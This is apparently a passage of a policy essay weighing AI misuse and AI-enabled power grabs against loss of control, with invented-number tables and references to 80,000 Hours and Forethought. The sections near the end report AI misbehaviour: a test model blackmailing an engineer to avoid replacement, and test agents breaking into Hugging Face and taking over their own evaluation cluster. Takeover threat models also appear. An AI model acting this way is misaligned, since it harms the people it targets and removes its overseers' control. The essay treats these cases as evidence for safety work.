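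80,000 Hours considers the case for concentrated power more directly. A developer without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety. If one country had all the power, the great powers couldn't fight each other. And if only one group had access to dangerous AI, terrorists wouldn't have it. All three claims are plausible, but they apply to a world where the struggle for control is already over. 80,000 Hours points out that the contest to become that one group could lead governments and companies to take much greater risks. It considers the net effect on other AI risks unclear.

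Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government. One response is to put several countries in charge of the project, which Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explores. These countries could watch each other, but they could also agree to keep everyone else out.

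### Giving a few independent bodies access

Several proposals are meant to keep strong AI from terrorists without leaving it to one group. Davidson and colleagues and 80,000 Hours suggest giving auditors and legislators access to the strongest models. In one of Forethought's designs, a central project does only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. Private companies then adapt its models and compete to sell them. Another proposal would make the leading developer sell rivals a somewhat weaker model, trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.

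A small group of independent bodies might be a good compromise, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose each body holding a copy of a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of having it stolen, and a would-be ruler has a 30% chance of gaining control of any one body.

| Bodies with a copy | Chance that thieves get it in a year | Chance that the ruler controls every copy |
|---|---|---|
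| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% | Almost zero |

Going from one body to five removes nearly all the risk of monopoly and adds about four percentage points to the risk of theft. A further increase to 50 barely reduces the risk of monopoly and makes theft very likely. But these figures hold only if the bodies are independent. If the president appoints the heads of all five, he may control all five copies, and the chance of a monopoly is still 30%.

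The bodies could instead use the model through the developer's own computers, which would leave no extra copies to steal. But the developer could then cut them off during a crisis, when they needed the model most. Forethought's hybrid project has a related weakness. Its limits would be government policy, and Forethought hasn't seen a convincing plan to stop such a project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

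80,000 Hours also warns that efforts to prevent concentration of power can backfire, for instance by provoking opposition from people who would gain from it. It favors work that a power-seeker would find hard to exploit, such as transparency rules and audits of models' goals, over detailed accounts of how a takeover might succeed. Audits are also useful because they can reveal a model's own unwanted goals as well as any secret loyalty to someone else.

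### One priority or two?

If no such measure is available, the choice depends on which danger is worse. Suppose three policies lead to these risks over the next few decades (the numbers are again invented).

| Policy | Catastrophic attack by a small group | Permanent seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the best models | 3% | 1% |
| One closed project | 1% | 3% |
| Several closed projects, with access for independent bodies | 1.5% | 1.5% |

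If the two outcomes are equally bad, the third policy is best, with a total risk of 3% compared with 4% for each of the others. It stays best as long as neither outcome is more than three times as bad as the other. People who agree on every probability in the table could therefore still prefer different policies. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is five times as bad as the attack should prefer to publish the models, and someone who thinks the reverse should prefer the single project.

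Treating "AI misuse" as a single priority is therefore misleading. A campaign to ban open-weight models may prevent attacks, but its supporters should weigh that benefit against any added risk of a seizure of power. Supporters of wider access should likewise take into account any added risk of attacks. A funder who pays for both campaigns without comparing them will spend some of the money undoing what the rest achieves.

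## Is AI misuse neglected, and does it deserve attention ahead of loss of control?

Extra work usually achieves more on a problem few people have worked on, because the first people to work on it can take the easiest opportunities. This was one of Karnofsky's main reasons for choosing AI in 2016. Only a few organisations then focused on the risks of advanced AI. Most had links to the effective altruism movement, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research. The largest private donor he knew of was Elon Musk, who had paid for most of a three-year grant programme on safe AI before turning his attention to OpenAI, a non-profit at the time.

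Work on misuse had barely started, and Open Philanthropy had held only initial conversations about which kinds to worry about. A year later, misuse was still well behind alignment. Dewey said Open Philanthropy had made large grants for alignment research to groups in Berkeley and Montreal, but he called its efforts on misuse and other strategic questions "pretty scattered and experimental".

### How many people work on it now?

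The field has grown a lot since then, but the gap remains. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while many other AI risks have only tens of people working on them. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people, not all full-time, working on AI-enabled concentration of power at a handful of organisations. By September 2025 it had found only one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million, although private donors had given more.

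Biosecurity is much better funded. 80,000 Hours puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, at least 250 times that single round of grants. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, estimates in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that philanthropists alone give about $1 billion a year to pandemic prevention, and that total spending on preventing the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion. The estimates differ partly because it is unclear which health spending counts. Even $10 billion is less than 1% of the $1.6 trillion a year he cites for climate finance.

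Nuclear security is harder to compare, since governments do most of the work and philanthropists have recently been leaving the field. But one part of it has a close equivalent in AI. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would need to check what the other's chips were doing. Tom Milton, whose company builds prototype tools for this, estimates that about 50 engineers worldwide work on the problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he contrasts this with the billions of dollars the United States spent on Project Vela, which detected nuclear tests during the Cold War.

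These counts make misuse look somewhat more neglected than it is, because they include only people who think of themselves as working on AI. A judge who blocks an unlawful order helps prevent a seizure of power, and a police officer who arrests a terrorist may prevent an attack that AI would have made worse. 80,000 Hours accepts that many people in government, law and universities work against concentrated power in general. But few of them are preparing for an army or civil service that no longer needs people.

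Hacking and biological weapons get more attention than other kinds of misuse. AI companies test their models for both, block some dangerous requests and investigate suspicious customers. They have commercial reasons for this, because businesses pay for protection against hackers and no company wants its product to help cause a plague. A company has much less reason to pay someone to investigate whether its own chief executive could misuse its AI.

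Even the better-staffed areas have gaps. Luke Muehlhauser, who now leads grantmaking on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, wants new organisations that work solely on testing how easily AI could enable biological attacks, and others that test models for hidden goals. He told 80,000 Hours that many such projects could attract substantial funding but lack people willing to build them. If he is right, donors can't fix the neglect with money alone.

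Governments have set up AI institutes since 2016, but some are very small. The American institute that tests advanced AI runs on about $15 million a year, a twenty-fifth of what the United States spends on military marching bands. 80,000 Hours reports that Britain spends roughly 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy. Since the American economy is roughly eight times larger, this implies a British budget of nearly $100 million.

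### Did talk of misuse lead to premature regulation?

Karnofsky hesitated to fund work on misuse because people whose job was to think and talk about it would want as much attention for it as possible, and that attention might bring regulation too soon. He thought the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did a lot of good, so strict rules would have slowed useful work or driven research underground or abroad, and might also have turned AI researchers against any discussion of risk.

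He also thought exaggerated publicity had already made premature regulation a real possibility, so he was interested in funding careful public analysis of whether governments should act, even if the result was only a case for not acting yet.

American law has not developed in the way he feared. The state transparency laws and the federal rules on synthetic DNA came after AI models had shown impressive abilities in biology and hacking, and American companies have kept training more powerful models. 80,000 Hours was worried in late 2026 about too little regulation. Its podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Tough rules on AI didn't have that much support, even after Democrats won heavily in the midterm elections. Wiblin sees more hope for measures already popular in both parties, such as requiring companies to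 protect their models from theft, restoring controls on chip exports to China and protecting whistleblowers.

This doesn't show that Karnofsky was wrong to be careful, since the early funders' caution may be one reason there was no backlash. But the caution probably had a downside. Open Philanthropy put its early money mainly into technical research, and the field that studies concentration of power is still tiny ten years later.

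His fear may be more relevant now than it was then. Wiblin expects that Congress will slow the AI race only after another shock at least as bad as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Legislators would then have to choose from whatever proposals already existed. A law written in a few weeks of alarm could easily be badly designed, or give a president emergency powers over AI that he later misuses. The careful analysis that Karnofsky wanted in 2016 would be especially useful then, but only if someone had already done it.

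### Do voluntary commitments work?

Without strong laws, protection depends largely on what companies choose to do. In 2026 OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was alarmingly good at hacking, and it paused its biggest training project. 80,000 Hours notes that companies almost never do this, but also that OpenAI later released Astra even though tests couldn't prove the model was safe. A company may therefore accept a setback without a law forcing it to, but outsiders might not want to rely on that, since a company that waits too long can lose customers to its rivals.

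Anthropic is a similarly mixed example. It let METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spend 11 weeks inside the company with data that almost nobody outside had seen. METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing much of the work. Anthropic then redacted a large part of the report. Some redactions may have protected legitimate secrets, but readers can't check that.

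Voluntary commitments are also weak protection against seizures of power, because the person who makes the promise may be the person it is meant to restrain. Employees are then an important safeguard, if they can speak out. According to 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind has staff sign contracts that bar them for life from criticising anything Google does, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on evidence that Wiblin considers weak at best. This is a critic's account, but if it is even roughly right, an employee who suspected that a model had a secret loyalty would have good reason to keep quiet.

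The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Such an accord can help executives who want to be careful but fear their competitors won't be. It does much less to stop an executive who wants power, because he can ignore it when the opportunity comes. It also can't restrain a president who wants to misuse AI himself.

Pressure on companies may make some of their promises more reliable. Wiblin argues that staff objections, journalists' investigations and public campaigns have changed companies' behaviour surprisingly often, given how little effort has gone into them. The companies compete fiercely for researchers, many of whom don't want to work for a firm with a bad reputation. This gives ordinary employees some influence, though it will shrink if AI replaces them.

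### Is concentration of power too hard to stop?

80,000 Hours takes seriously the objection that work on this problem may be futile. If AI improves so fast that a single developer has vastly superior systems, what happens next may be up to that developer. Most people who could gain from concentrated power are also already powerful, so they can obstruct reforms and hide what they are doing.

It gives several reasons not to give up. Nobody knows yet whether AI will improve that fast, and most of today's powerful people have their own reasons to resist a takeover. Some measures, such as audits, also look feasible, though so few people have tried anything that it is hard to tell how well they would work.

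The objection is strongest for the period after one group has pulled far ahead, when a new law might achieve nothing. It is much weaker against work done earlier, while an army is still deciding what its robots should obey and a company still needs hundreds of researchers. The work is therefore urgent, and money spent too late could be wasted.

### Are coups as important as AI takeover?

Davidson thinks AI-enabled coups are comparable in importance to AI takeover, and much more neglected. He argues that the two could happen in very similar ways, with AI systems coming to run much of the army, government and economy while serving aims, whether a person's or the AI's own, that most people would reject. He also thinks someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize power first in the country that leads in AI.

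Davidson adds that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, it would still be well worth working on because it is neglected. As a simple illustration, suppose the value of one more person working on a problem is proportional to the stakes and to how responsive the problem is to effort, and inversely proportional to the number of people already working on it. The staffing numbers in the first two rows are close to 80,000 Hours' estimates, and the other numbers are invented.

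| Problem | Stakes | Responsiveness | People already working on it | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Seizure of power | 10 | 1 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Seizure of power, if it is harder to prevent | 10 | 0.3 | 50 | 0.06 |
| Seizure of power, after the field grows | 10 | 1 | 200 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the next person does twice as much good by working on seizures of power, even though the stakes are a tenth as large. The advantage disappears if the problem is much harder to influence, or once about 100 people work on it. So neglect may be a good reason for the next few dozen people to choose this problem, but not for most of the field to switch to it.

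### What if nobody can control the AI?

If AI becomes uncontrollable, it may hardly matter what any person meant to do with it. Todd, who thinks loss of control is perhaps the greatest risk from AI, compares people trying to control far more capable machines to 100 chimpanzees trying to manipulate 10,000 humans. He reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, consider the control problem basically impossible to solve with current methods. If they are right, a would-be dictator who used those methods to build AI far more capable than humans would lose power along with everyone else.

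This view reduces the importance of misuse but doesn't eliminate it. If there is a 40% chance that nobody learns to control AI much more capable than people, human intentions still matter in the other 60% of cases. They also matter before AI reaches that level, since AI that could help a terrorist with a pathogen can be far less capable than AI that could overpower humanity.

Misuse would become relatively more important if researchers learned how to control AI. Karnofsky expected in 2016 that if researchers found promising ways to prevent accidents, people could usefully turn their attention to misuse.

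A more surprising argument is that a coup might even be good news. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. Suppose also that a human takeover would end the race to build more powerful AI, so that no AI takeover could follow. If the chance of an AI takeover was otherwise 20%, the coup would destroy 10% of the future's value but prevent an expected loss of 20%.

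The flaw in this argument is that coups are most likely to succeed where alignment has gone well, because a plotter who relies on AI can succeed only if the AI hands power to him instead of keeping it. If the chance of an AI takeover in those cases was only 2%, the coup would destroy 10% of the future's value to save 2%. It also might not end the race between countries. And because a plotter would have few people to check his AI, his attempt could give a disobedient AI its best opportunity to take power.

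The argument does show that measures against coups can affect the risk of AI takeover. For instance, anyone who wants to keep several rival developers in business to prevent a coup should also consider the pressure that competition puts on safety.

For someone choosing between technologies, loss of control is probably a better reason than misuse to put AI first. Loss of control requires a technology that can make plans, which viruses and warheads can't do, so work on biotechnology or nuclear weapons does little to reduce this danger. By contrast, people who never work on AI, such as those who check DNA orders, can reduce much of the risk from terrorists. Seizures of power are closer to loss of control in this respect, because AI's ability to replace soldiers and officials is central to both.

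### What did the 2026 incidents change?

Before 2026, misuse had a much longer record of real cases than loss of control, for which the evidence came largely from tests. In one test that Todd describes, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model access to emails about a plan to replace it and about an engineer's affair. The model used the affair to blackmail the engineer in 90% of runs. This result is worrying, but researchers had constructed the situation.

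The attack on Hugging Face happened outside any such scenario. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and eventually took over the computer cluster running their own evaluation. Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the American government's AI institute and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed the case in a series of lectures in November 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't aiming for a complete takeover.

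Christiano warns that a group of uncontrolled AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. That is one researcher's judgement, and defeating a state is a very large step from cheating in a test. Still, the incident strengthens the case for prioritising loss of control more than the case for prioritising misuse, because nobody had told the agents to break in.

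The incident is also relevant to misuse, since agents that can break into a company without instructions could presumably do so for a criminal who asked. It also gives plotters another reason to distrust their own AI. If public concern now draws more people to loss of control, concentration of power could become even more neglected by comparison.

### Work that helps with both

Choosing between misuse and loss of control matters less where the same work reduces both. Security that hinders thieves and power-seeking executives also makes it harder for an AI to tamper with its own training. Audits for hidden goals also help with both problems, and monitoring AI agents inside a company may reveal that they are working for themselves or for a plotter.

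Some of Wiblin's proposals would probably have the same double benefit. He suggests letting companies use a model internally only if it finished training at least six months earlier. The rule is meant to slow down AI's role in improving AI, but it would also reduce the lead an executive could gain by keeping the newest model for himself. Tools that verify which model is running on a chip could help too. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model parameters. Such a tool is mainly useful for enforcing a pause in training, but inspectors might also use it to check whether a company had swapped an approved model for another.

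In other cases the two aims conflict, since more obedient AI is also more useful to a tyrant. Diplomacy raises a similar problem. Julian Gewirtz, a historian who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, told 80,000 Hours that when Chinese discussions mention "extreme loss-of-control risks", they mean losing political control as well as losing control of AI systems. An agreement with Beijing to keep AI under control could therefore make a rogue AI less likely while doing nothing for people who want to be free of the Communist Party.

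How people argue for these measures also matters. Davidson suggests that governments unconvinced by the evidence for misalignment might slow AI development because they fear a coup. That could work, since politicians understand threats to their power. But a leader who hears this warning might put his own allies in charge of AI companies, which would make a coup easier.

### Where does 80,000 Hours put misuse?

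80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but until recently its main AI article was mostly about loss of control. In June 2025, it announced in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) that it had added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. It said that working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover, because so few people were doing so. It also acknowledged that the problem might look less pressing after more study, or might add little danger if people dealt with the other problems on the list.

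By mid-2026, 80,000 Hours listed loss of control, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics among its core problems. It listed "catastrophic AI misuse" among its emerging priorities, alongside subjects such as the moral status of digital minds. That label covers only part of what Karnofsky meant, so its apparently low rank does not apply to his whole concern. The table shows roughly where 80,000 Hours placed the parts.

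| Kind of misuse | Where it appears on the list | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers and executives who use AI to gain or keep power | Extreme power concentration | Core problem |
| Attackers who use AI to make a pathogen | Engineered pandemics | Core problem |
| Major powers that fight with AI-designed weapons | Great power conflict, which now includes nuclear weapons | Core problem |
| Anyone who uses AI to invent new weapons of mass destruction | Catastrophic AI misuse | Emerging priority |

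This division suggests that misuse doesn't have a single level of neglect or a single best remedy, though the categories overlap somewhat, since the 80,000 Hours article on misuse also discusses pathogens and arms races. Todd says that pandemic prevention most needs people who can build organisations and engineer things such as cheaper protective equipment. Work on concentrated power needs people who can audit AI models or write contracts between governments and AI companies. A funder who wanted to reduce AI misuse would have to judge these areas separately, and would find that large parts of the work already belonged to other causes.

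The list also ranks problems by how much one more person can help, not by how dangerous they are. 80,000 Hours says it is fairly sure that some of the order is wrong. Since April 2025 it has not actively investigated problems unrelated to advanced AI, so the list is not a fresh comparison of AI with other problems. The list draws on advice from Coefficient Giving and from Forethought, where Davidson works, so its high ranking for concentration of power is not independent support for his view.
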